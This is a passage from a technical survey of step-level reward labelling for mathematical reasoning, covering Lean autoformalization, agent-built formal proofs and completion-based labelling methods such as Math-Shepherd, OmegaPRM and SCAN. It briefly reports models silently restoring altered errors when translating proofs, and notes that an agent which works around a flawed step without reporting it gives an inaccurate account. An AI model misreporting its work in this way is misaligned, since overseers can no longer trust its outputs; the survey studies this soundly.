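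To find errors in a solution, the translator must also preserve its mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by changing one number or symbol in a correct proof. For example, "from $2x + 3 = 17$ we get $2x = 14$" might become "we get $2x = 16$". They then asked seven models to translate the altered proof and checked whether the Lean code contained the original or the altered version.

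Five of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept the altered number or symbol in an average of only 6.3% of the outputs that clearly contained one version or the other, and restored the original in the rest. Two systems designed for translating proofs, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept the change 41.8% and 26.1% of the time. A translator that corrected errors in this way would turn the faulty step 5 into $-x = -14$, and Lean would accept it.

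Gui and colleagues asked for code that compiles, which encourages models to repair errors. They suggest that prompts or training that reward preserving errors might help. Translating each step as a separate statement could also help, since on one of the two problem sets ProofBridge kept 79% of changed numbers in theorem statements but only 39% of those in proofs. All seven models are older than the newest ones in *Beyond Compilation*, and those newer models' accuracy on correct textbook statements doesn't show how often they repair a wrong step.

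### The large formalizations of 2026

Large formal statements have become far easier to prove in the past year. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the entire classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Han Yangmei (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that formalizing by hand just one part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, took 15 people six years.

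Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a formalization 43.1 million lines long. People still had a large role. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematical work, and the agents started from a blueprint of the proof.

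Anthropic's agents needed less direction to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. For mathematical guidance, one researcher occasionally gave them short instructions about what to prioritise. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs.

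In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* a repeat in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. The proof was one seventh as long as the first run's and took a third as many output tokens. But the agents had a head start, because they were given a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the first run.

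The first run used about 6 billion output tokens, and the second therefore used about 2 billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first run and $80,000 for the second. Input tokens would add to this, possibly by a lot, because agents often reread files.

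Missing library theorems are also becoming less of a problem. In November, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the Lean version as a library of about 16 million lines that new proofs can import.

### One theorem and millions of steps

Formalizing a famous theorem avoids most of the translation problem because only the final statement and the definitions it relies on have to be faithful. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement is one line that Mathlib already contained, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents' statement matches Mathlib's. The agents could prove it in any way that Lean accepts, and none of the 29,500 intermediate theorems had to match a sentence in a published paper.

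Step labels instead require a faithful translation of every step, including the wrong ones. In the classification project, Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. For one of them, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the team found a problem in a published argument and used a different argument. This was the right decision for establishing the theorem, but a step label must record the problem, and an agent that avoids the problem without reporting it fails to provide that label.

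The computing cost depends on how hard the steps are. The first Fermat run used about 200,000 output tokens per intermediate theorem, or roughly $8 at the price above. At that rate, checking 800,000 steps, the number of labels in PRM800K, would cost about $6.5 million. Most steps in competition solutions are much easier. If each took 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about $64,000, well below the earlier estimate of $400,000 for human labels. Kamoi and colleagues lower the cost of translation further by choosing tasks that suit formal verification.

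These figures leave out checking that each translation is faithful. If an expert spent one minute per step on this, it would take as long as the earlier estimate for labelling the steps by hand. A model can do this instead, but the labels then depend on its judgment as well as on Lean's proof check.

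## Labelling steps by sampling completions

Sampling completions doesn't require an expert to read each step or a translation into a formal language. Two groups developed the method independently in the winter of 2023–24. *Math-Shepherd* was published first and took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by playing on from it many times. Its labels estimate how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, which is different from whether the step is valid.

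### From completions to labels

To label step $t$, the method cuts the solution after that step and gives the problem and the steps so far to a completer. The completer writes $N$ continuations, which end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and a program compares each with the known answer $a^*$. The hard label is 1 if any of them is right:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

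The soft label is the share that are right:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

Here are some invented counts for the fraction problem from earlier, whose answer is 14, with $N = 8$.

| Last step before the cut | Right completions | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5x = 6x - 14$ (valid) | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| $-x = 14$ (sign slip) | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 |
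| $11x = -14$ ($6x$ moved with the wrong sign) | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| $x = -14/11$ (follows from the line above) | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.00 |

Sampling more completions makes a bad step more likely to get a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a bad step 5% of the time, the chance of that label is $1 - 0.95^N$ with $N$ completions, which is 19% for 4 completions, 34% for 8 and 81% for 32. A soft label only becomes more precise, with a standard error of at most 0.18 for 8 completions and 0.09 for 32.

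### Math-Shepherd's data and results

*Math-Shepherd* trained generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters, sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each, and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. LLemma-7B, a small open model for mathematics, then generated eight completions from every step. If the solutions average six steps, that comes to about 21 million completions. *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRMs on the hard (yes-or-no) labels, mainly because they fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

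They tested each PRM by using it to choose among 256 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and MATH500, the 500 held-out MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used.

| Generator | Choice among samples | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | majority vote | 88.0 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | ORM | 91.8 | 40.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | PRM | 93.2 | 44.5 |
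| LLaMA2-70B | vote weighted by PRM | 92.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-67B | majority vote | 88.2 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-67B | ORM | 92.6 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | PRM | 93.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | vote weighted by PRM | 92.5 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat the ORM by about one point on GSM8K and two to four points on MATH500. The size of the reward model also mattered. A small reward model choosing among a large generator's solutions did worse than a plain majority vote.

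In reinforcement learning, rewarding every step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same algorithm with an ORM, which needs no step labels, achieved most of this gain, reaching 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards added the remaining 2.3 and 1.7 points. On MATH500, using the PRM to choose among the improved model's solutions gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. The researchers suggest that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model.

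To check the labels, the researchers marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels from four completions by LLaMA2-70B matched the human marks 86% of the time. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, matched at most 76% of the time. The 86% is a weak guide to the accuracy of the dataset, because the margin of error with 160 steps is about five points either way, and the dataset's labels came from a much smaller model with eight completions per step. In the check, accuracy declined with more than four completions. The check also covered only the easier of the two problem sets.

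Completers did noticeably worse on questions that were not in their training data. The researchers conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance, which is easy for published training sets but harder for new problems.

These results are for models from 2023. Today's leading models solve nearly every problem in GSM8K and MATH, so the accuracies are of historical interest, though the labelling procedure has stayed relevant longer.

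### MiPS: soft labels and code

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang and Li of Math-Shepherd) describes the other early version, model-induced process supervision (MiPS). It uses soft labels, and the generator serves as its own completer. Wang, Li and colleagues also extended the method to simple Python problems by treating each line of code as a step and replacing the known answer with hidden tests that the finished program must pass.

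MiPS improved accuracy over a reward model trained on outcomes by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on the Python problems. On MATH it still did worse than majority voting, possibly because Wang and colleagues had to use a smaller reward model there to save compute.

They also found that soft and hard labels call for different ways of combining step scores. An imperfect completer often fails from a sound step, so soft labels tend to be too low and a solution's lowest step score is not very informative. Hard labels tend to be too high, which makes the highest score uninformative. With soft labels, the best of three 7-billion-parameter models got 80.3% on GSM8K by ranking solutions on their highest step score and 77.8% by ranking them on their lowest. With hard labels, it got 78.1% using the highest score and 79.2% using the lowest. Lightman and colleagues, whose labels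 came from people, had seen little difference between using the product of the step scores and using the lowest score.

Scores for early steps were the least useful. In most experiments, accuracy rose as the researchers included scores for the last few steps, then dropped once they added scores for the early ones. A completer starting from the first line still has to solve nearly the whole problem, so its success depends mostly on the steps it has yet to write.

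### Binary search for the first error

Both methods sample completions from every step, including those after the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this work with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error. It uses binary search, which halves the range of possible locations with each test.

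Suppose a solution with a wrong answer has 16 steps and the first error is in step 7. The algorithm samples eight completions after step 8, and none is right, so it searches steps 1 to 8. Some completions after step 4 are right, which puts the error in steps 5 to 8. Some completions after step 6 are right but none after step 7 is, so step 7 is the first error. That takes four tests and $4 \times 8 = 32$ completions, whereas testing all 16 steps would take $16 \times 8 = 128$. In general, a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ completions per test needs about $k \log_2 M$ completions instead of $kM$.

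The search assumes that the completer can succeed from any point before the first error and from no point after it. If the completer had by luck reached the correct answer from step 8 despite an earlier error, the search would have continued in the wrong half, and later tests would not have corrected the mistake.

The fourfold saving is also measured against a wasteful alternative. A simpler method, testing steps in order and stopping at the first error, takes seven tests in this example. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) compared this method with binary search on 800 wrong solutions averaging about ten steps. Testing in order took about 210,000 completions and binary search about 134,000, a saving of 36%. The saving should be larger for longer solutions.

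In OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues cut each solution into roughly 16 pieces of similar length without looking for natural steps, so a cut can fall mid-sentence. They suggest that a PRM doesn't need steps with clear boundaries. Arbitrary cuts would be a problem if the goal were to show people where an argument fails, because half a sentence is hard to call right or wrong.

### The search tree

Each test produces eight complete solutions, which a simple search discards. OmegaPRM keeps them in a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are the steps that extend them. If six of the eight completions from step 4 are right, the other two presumably contain an error after step 4. The algorithm can run a binary search on both wrong solutions, and it already has an estimate for their first four steps.

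The tree soon holds more candidates than the algorithm can search, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Let $v(s)$ be the share of right completions from a partial solution $s$, $\ell(r)$ the length in tokens of a completion $r$, and $n(s)$ the number of times the algorithm has already selected $s$. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\alpha^{1 - v(s)}\,\beta^{\,\ell(r)/L} \;+\; c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i n(s_i)}}{1 + n(s)},$$

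where the sum runs over the partial solutions in the tree. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$, $L = 500$ and $c = 0.125$.

The first term favours wrong completions from starting points with high success rates, and slightly favours shorter completions. A 500-token completion gets 0.83 if seven of the eight completions from the same point were right, but only 0.49 if one was. The term automates the search for what Lightman and colleagues call "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, using the completer's success rate in place of a PRM's score. The second term favours partial solutions that the algorithm has rarely selected. After 100 selections in total, it adds 1.25 for a partial solution never selected and 0.11 for one selected ten times.

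The algorithm runs up to 100 searches per problem. Luo and colleagues first sampled 32 solutions to each of the 12,000 training problems and dropped those the model always or never solved, because completions of such problems reveal little about individual steps. This filter removes the hardest problems, where help with finding errors might be most valuable.

### What OmegaPRM gained

With the same amount of computing, testing every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues then kept a random 1.5 million for training. Binary search saves only about a factor of four at this length, so most of the improvement presumably comes from reusing completions.

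The practical gain is smaller than the number of labels suggests, because solutions from the same tree share many of their steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, for problems combining text and images, randomly discarding most of the completion-labelled solutions did only mild harm. Training on a well-chosen 10% matched or beat training on the full set. The best solutions to keep contained both right and wrong steps, with reliable labels.

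OmegaPRM's headline result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. The 51% is for one solution per problem, and the 69.4% is for a vote among 64 solutions, weighted by the PRM's scores. An unweighted majority vote among 64 solutions reached 67.2%. Voting therefore accounts for 16.2 of the 18.4 points, and the PRM's weighting for the other 2.2, or 11 problems out of 500.

A PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels gave no improvement over voting in this test, and one trained on PRM800K improved on it by 0.4 points. OmegaPRM gave a somewhat larger improvement with a weaker generator, Gemma 2 27B, which scored 42.3% with a single solution, 54.7% with voting and 58.2% with the PRM.

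OmegaPRM uses hard labels to steer its search and soft labels to train the PRM. On a small test set of labelled steps, Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. *Math-Shepherd* had found no substantial difference, but *MM-PRM* (2025) also found that soft labels worked better. It used OmegaPRM to produce about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 school problems with images. Its generator solved 33.9% of the test problems with a single solution. Choosing among 16 solutions with a PRM trained on soft labels raised this to between 37.4% and 43.4%, depending on how the step scores were combined. With hard labels the range was 33.8% to 37.0%, so the PRM did not always help.

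### Adaptive allocation of completions

OmegaPRM still samples the same number of completions at every point it tests. In 2025, two groups varied that number.

EpicPRM, a method from Sun and colleagues, starts with 16 completions of the whole problem and adds more, up to 72, until at least 10 are right. Sampling stops early on easy problems, and hard ones get enough completions to give a meaningful success rate. EpicPRM also varies where the binary search begins, because generators tend to make their first error early in hard problems and late in easy ones. On the same 800 wrong solutions, it used about 70,000 completions, roughly half as many as ordinary binary search. The number of points tested fell only from 2,620 to 2,539, so almost all of the saving came from sampling fewer completions at each point.

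EpicPRM also changes the test for a correct step. It divides the completer's success rate after the step by its success rate on the problem from scratch, and accepts the step if the ratio is above 0.5. A step in a very hard problem can therefore pass with a low success rate, and a step that sharply lowers the success rate on an easy problem fails even if a few completions still reach the correct answer.

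Producing EpicPRM's 50,000 labels took four A100 graphics processors about 260 hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the labels cost about $2,100, or 4 cents each. At that rate, 800,000 labels would cost about $33,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $400,000 for human labels. But the models that generated the completions had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models or longer solutions would cost more. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists computing cost among the method's limitations.

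Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, choose the number of completions separately for each step. Their method samples six completions, estimates how uncertain the success rate is, and samples more, up to 32 in total, if the estimate is too uncertain. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 completions on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7. This makes sense for soft labels, because success rates near one half are the hardest to estimate precisely. With hard labels, a single success settles the label, so only steps with very low success rates would need many completions.

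The accuracy gains that Ma and colleagues report are hard to interpret because they say they took training problems from MATH500, which is also one of their test sets.

### Why the method needs known answers

These methods remove the annotator, but someone still has to supply problems with answers that a program can check. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that open-ended tasks would require a different version of the method. For code, someone has to write the tests.

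The answers should also be hard to guess. Half of the 10,000 problems behind *MM-PRM* are multiple choice. If a question has four options, a completer that guesses at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, so nearly every step would get a hard label of 1. This may be one reason hard labels did so badly there.

The method excludes proofs because the theorem is given and the argument is the whole answer. The completer can finish a partial proof eight times, but a program has no reference answer to check the results against. Someone would have to judge whether each finished proof is sound, so labelling one step would require eight of the judgments that the method was meant to avoid. A proof assistant could check completions written in Lean, but only after someone had translated the theorem and the partial proof into Lean.

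## Why sampled completions mislabel steps, and the attempted corrections

Knowing the answer to a problem does not guarantee accurate step labels. Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team sampled eight completions from each step of solutions to about 500,000 problems and trained PRMs on the resulting labels. These PRMs were worse at locating errors than one trained on PRM800K, a smaller set of human labels.

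Zhang and colleagues attribute the mislabeling to the difference between a step's validity and its value. Completion labels measure value, the chance that one particular completer reaches the correct answer from that step, so training on them produces a value model instead of a model that judges whether the current step is correct.

The way steps are labeled also affects how to rank whole solutions. If each step's score estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds, multiplying the scores counts the same chance repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for process reward models trained on completions, whereas the product or minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgments.

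### How often each error occurs

A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of its $N$ completions succeeds. This happens with probability $1 - (1 - v)^N$, where $v$ is the completer's probability of success from that step. The step's validity affects the label only by changing $v$, and other things change $v$ too. A wrong step gets the label "correct" (a false positive) if the completer repairs the mistake at least once. A correct step gets the label "wrong" (a false negative) if the completer fails every time for some other reason, such as the difficulty of the remaining work.

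In the table, the completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time from a wrong step and 5% of the time from a correct step in a very hard problem.

| Completions | Wrong step labelled correct | Correct step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Sampling more completions reduces false negatives but adds false positives. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because with enough completions they converge to 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the correct one, ranking the wrong step higher.

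This explains why the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* matched human marks less often as the number of completions per step rose above four. *Math-Shepherd* attributes the decline to false positives. The check used grade-school problems, where a completer nearly always succeeds from a correct step, so extra completions corrected few false negatives and mostly gave wrong steps more chances to pass. The soft labels moved closer to the human marks as the number of completions grew.

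Agreement is much lower on competition problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human marks in PRM800K's test set. The labels matched the human marks on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, compared with 86% in *Math-Shepherd*'s check. Larger completers did no better. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1% of the human marks, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched 65.5%.

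### Completers that repair mistakes

A better completer succeeds more often from correct steps, which reduces false negatives, but it also repairs more mistakes. If it recovers from a wrong step 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 99.9%. Current reasoning models are especially likely to repair mistakes because they often reread and correct their work.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, a solution factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary completion labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. A completer can still reach the right answer by testing 481 for factors, so mistakes of this kind often get the label "correct".

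*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how mislabelled steps shift the apparent location of the first mistake. It used four open models to complete the 3,400 human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. On problems that a model rarely solved, it tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from sound steps. When a strong Qwen mathematics model placed the error too late, it was mostly on problems it usually solved, where it could repair the mistake.

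Reasoning models add another difficulty because they correct mistakes within their solutions. *Beyond the First Error* points out that correct and incorrect steps often alternate in these solutions. The completer's success rate may therefore fall after a mistake, rise after the repair and fall again later, so binary search may find a later mistake instead of the first.

### Thresholds and soft labels

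Requiring more than one success reduces false positives but rejects more correct steps. If at least four of eight completions must succeed, a wrong step from which 10% of completions recover passes 0.5% of the time. But a correct step with a 30% success rate then fails 81% of the time, compared with 6% when one success is enough.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels that counted a step as correct based on its share of successful completions, with thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. As the threshold rose, the PRMs got worse both at choosing the best of eight answers and at finding errors. Accepting any step with at least one successful completion worked best, so correct steps labeled as wrong probably did more damage in their data than wrong steps labeled as correct.

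EpicPRM uses a stricter test than accepting any step that can lead to a right answer, but its cutoff is relative to the completer's success rate on the whole problem. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoff by checking it against human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked wrong still led to right answers, so the looser rule would have accepted them.

Another option is to drop doubtful solutions instead of relabelling their steps. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* compares two subsets, each a quarter of a dataset with 16 completions per step. The subsets had similar shares of steps labelled wrong, at 12.6% and 11.0%, but the average success rate was 0.60 in the first and 0.72 in the second. The second subset trained a better PRM. It also favoured solutions that mix right and wrong steps, so more reliable labels may not explain the whole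 difference. The researchers conclude that a step labelled correct because very few of its completions succeeded acts like a wrong step mislabelled as correct.

Soft labels at least record that such a step rarely succeeded. Ma and colleagues argue that they also limit the harm from uncertain cases, because a label near 0.5 has a weaker effect on training. This is only partly true. Under cross-entropy, training moves a PRM's score in proportion to the gap between score and label, so a label of 0.5 pulls a confident score toward 0.5. A success rate of 0.5 may also be an accurate measurement for a valid step in a hard problem, rather than a sign that the step's validity is in doubt.

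Whether soft labels help seems to depend on how noisy the data is. With 3 million training examples, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels. They then kept only the 1.5 million solutions where a model judge and the completions placed the first error at the same step. On this filtered set, hard labels did substantially better. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many fully correct steps a label below 1. The earlier results in favour of soft labels, from OmegaPRM and *MM-PRM*, used data without this filter.

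*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* keeps value as the target and treats the completions as limited evidence about it. This can account for the noise from sampling only a few completions, but it can't establish whether a step is valid, because a mistake that the completer repairs 60% of the time has a true value of 0.6.

### SCAN: using the completer's own success rate

Ding and colleagues try to reduce errors in completion labels without help from a stronger model. They use a measure they call self-confidence, the share of a model's own attempts at a problem that reach the right answer. Labels were more accurate on problems where this share was high.

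SCAN starts by having a small model write 64 or 128 solutions to each training problem. For problems with high self-confidence, it adds the solutions that reach the right answer directly to the training set and marks every step correct, which avoids sampling 80 completions for a ten-step solution. It samples completions only for solutions that reach a wrong answer, again on problems the model solves fairly often.

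Let $C$ be the self-confidence, $c_t$ the success rate after step $t$, and $e$ the first step from which every completion fails. The labels up to step $e$ are

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t < e - 2 \\ \min(c_t / C,\, 1) & \text{if } e - 2 \le t \le e. \end{cases}$$

Suppose $C$ is 0.8 and every completion from step 7 onward fails. If three of eight completions succeeded after step 5 and one after step 6, those steps get labels of 0.47 and 0.16, and steps 1 to 4 get 1. The soft labels allow for the completer's tendency to place the error slightly too late. Dividing by $C$ makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable, much as EpicPRM's ratio does.

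ProcessBench scores a PRM by F1, the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. SCAN's PRM scored 56.8 after training on 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.1 after examples from two other small models brought the total to 197,000. The same base model scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K and 28.9 after training on the *Math-Shepherd* labels.

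Ding and colleagues also report a gain of 39.2 points, but over the untrained base model prompted as a judge, which scored 19.9. This gain doesn't measure how much their corrections improve on ordinary completion labels.

Ding and colleagues put the cost of the labels at 6% of that of ordinary completion labelling. The larger dataset took about 375 processor-hours, or $750 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

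False negatives remain common on hard problems. The larger SCAN model accepted only 47.8% of the sound solutions to OlympiadBench problems, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. SCAN avoids many false negatives in its training data by leaving out problems the completer rarely solves, so its PRM may have been trained on too few difficult but correct arguments. SCAN also still produces one kind of false positive. It marks every step of a solution with a right answer as correct without checking, so it misses flawed reasoning behind right answers, which is the main concern of the safety argument.

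### Discarding completions that repair the step

Xie and colleagues address repairs more directly. They use a model judge to check each successful completion for a later line that explicitly corrects the step in question. If there is one, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the example with 481, a completion containing "481 is actually 13 × 37" would no longer count as a success for the step.

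With the completer used to build the training data, this raised agreement with human marks from 66.5% to 69.3%. The best combination of completer and judge reached 71.0%. The judge can detect only repairs written in the text, so it will probably miss a repair when the completer recomputes a value from an earlier line without showing the correction.

The judge does nothing for correct steps from which every completion fails. For these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the filtered labels and let it revise them. If $r_t$ is the PRM's score for a step and $y_t$ its current label, the new label is

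$$y_t' = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - y_t| > \delta \\ y_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.8, for example, gets a new label of 0.8. The PRM is then retrained and the process repeated, with $\delta$ lowered from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with ordinary completion labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. It improved less at choosing answers. Across four sets of problems, picking the best of eight solutions gave 71.5% accuracy with the original PRM and 75.9% with the final one, while a plain majority vote gave 75.8%.

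The relabelling assumes that when the PRM's prediction differs sharply from a label, the label is usually wrong. This is reasonable for scattered errors, since many correct labels for similar steps can outweigh a few wrong ones in training. It works less well for systematic errors. If completers nearly always repair a certain kind of mistake without mentioning it, the PRM learns to score that mistake as correct, so its prediction matches the wrong label and the relabelling leaves it in place.

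### CPMI: the change in the answer's likelihood

These corrections still rely on sampled completions, which take the most compute, so some methods use the known answer without sampling any. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, compared with several plausible wrong ones. They call the measure contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI).

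For a question $q$, a step $s_i$, the right answer $A$ and wrong answers $\tilde{A}_1, \dots, \tilde{A}_M$, it is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

In the fraction problem, the correct answer is 14, and $-14$ can serve as the only wrong answer. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.20 to 14 and 0.10 to $-14$. If a useful step changes these to 0.40 and 0.05, it scores $\log 2 + \log 2$, or about 1.4. If the sign slip $-x = 14$ changes them to 0.10 and 0.40, it scores about $-2.1$. The model has to answer immediately, so it cannot write out a correction first.

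The wrong answers are essential. When Lee and colleagues used only the right answer's term, the PRM separated correct from incorrect steps worse than chance. Its AUC, the probability that a random correct step outscores a random incorrect one, was 0.419, compared with 0.765 when they used both terms.

A model can compute these probabilities by processing existing text instead of generating new text. On a sample of 10,000 solutions, CPMI took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than sampling eight completions per step. The evidence that its labels are better is mixed. Training on them gave an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for completion labels from the same model, but the AUC was almost identical, at 0.765 and 0.759.

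CPMI avoids sampling noise and completions that repair an earlier error, but it still rewards progress towards an answer instead of validity. In the flawed solution from the beginning, "so $x = 14$" doesn't follow from $-x = 14$, yet it would score very well because it states the right answer. A valid step that only restates the problem would score about zero. Converting the scores to labels makes this worse. Lee and colleagues centre the scores on their median, so half of the labels fall at or below 0.5, no matter how few steps are wrong.

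Scores for early steps are also noisy, because the model is still far from an answer. Lee and colleagues therefore combined CPMI with completion labels for the start of a solution. This raised F1 to 36.8 and still took 70% less time than using completions throughout.

### Giving every step the final answer's label

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses even less computation by marking every step correct if the final answer is right and every step wrong if it isn't. Most of the false labels fall on valid steps that come before a mistake. But if the same opening line appears in many solutions, some copies will be labeled "correct" and others "wrong". A PRM trained on these labels in the usual way would learn what share of the solutions containing that line reach the right answer. That share is again the line's value, this time for the generator.

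FreePRM tries to limit the damage from conflicting labels by giving the PRM a third option. For each step it outputs probabilities for right, wrong and a "buffer", written $p^r$, $p^w$ and $p^b$, which add up to 1. The loss for a step is

$$\begin{cases} -\log(p^r + \beta p^b) & \text{if the copied label is "correct"} \\ -\log(p^w + \beta p^b) & \text{if it is "wrong",} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a valid step has the label "wrong" and the PRM outputs 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Without the buffer the loss would be 2.3, but when $\beta$ is 1 it is only 0.9, so the bad label has less influence. The randomness stops the PRM from putting everything in the buffer, which would otherwise bring the loss to zero. The final step has no buffer and gets extra weight, because its label is the most reliable.

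FreePRM, trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without their step labels, scored an F1 of 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a PRM that used the completion labels. In tests on 20% of the data, the random buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and the extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. However, the score fell to 41.7 with 40% of the data before rising to 53.0 with all of it, so differences of a few points between methods may not mean much.

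FreePRM doesn't need a completer, so it avoids the errors completers cause and the need to correct them. But its labels can't identify a mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer. It would mark all six steps of the flawed fraction solution as correct.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that neither copied outcomes nor completions assign blame according to whether a step is correct. Their PRM learns from final answers too, but it assumes that a solution fails if and only if at least one step is wrong. It estimates for each step the probability $p_t$ that an error has occurred by then, and combines these into one prediction for the solution:

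$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training compares only $\hat{p}$ with the outcome. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and step estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the prediction is 0.87, whereas a plain average would give 0.37. The PRM can therefore predict failure without marking the early steps wrong. Jia and colleagues first tried only the highest estimate, but the PRM became an ORM that gave a meaningful score only at the end. The weights prevent this by giving every step some influence.

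This comes closer to a definition of validity, but the assumption fails when a wrong step leads to a right answer. Training then pushes the process reward model to mark every step in the solution as correct.

### Learning to check steps from outcome verdicts

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, get much higher scores using only final answers as supervision. In TIPS, their method, a language model reasons in writing about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only this prediction. They hope that checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so that training also improves the step labels.

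They support this with a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

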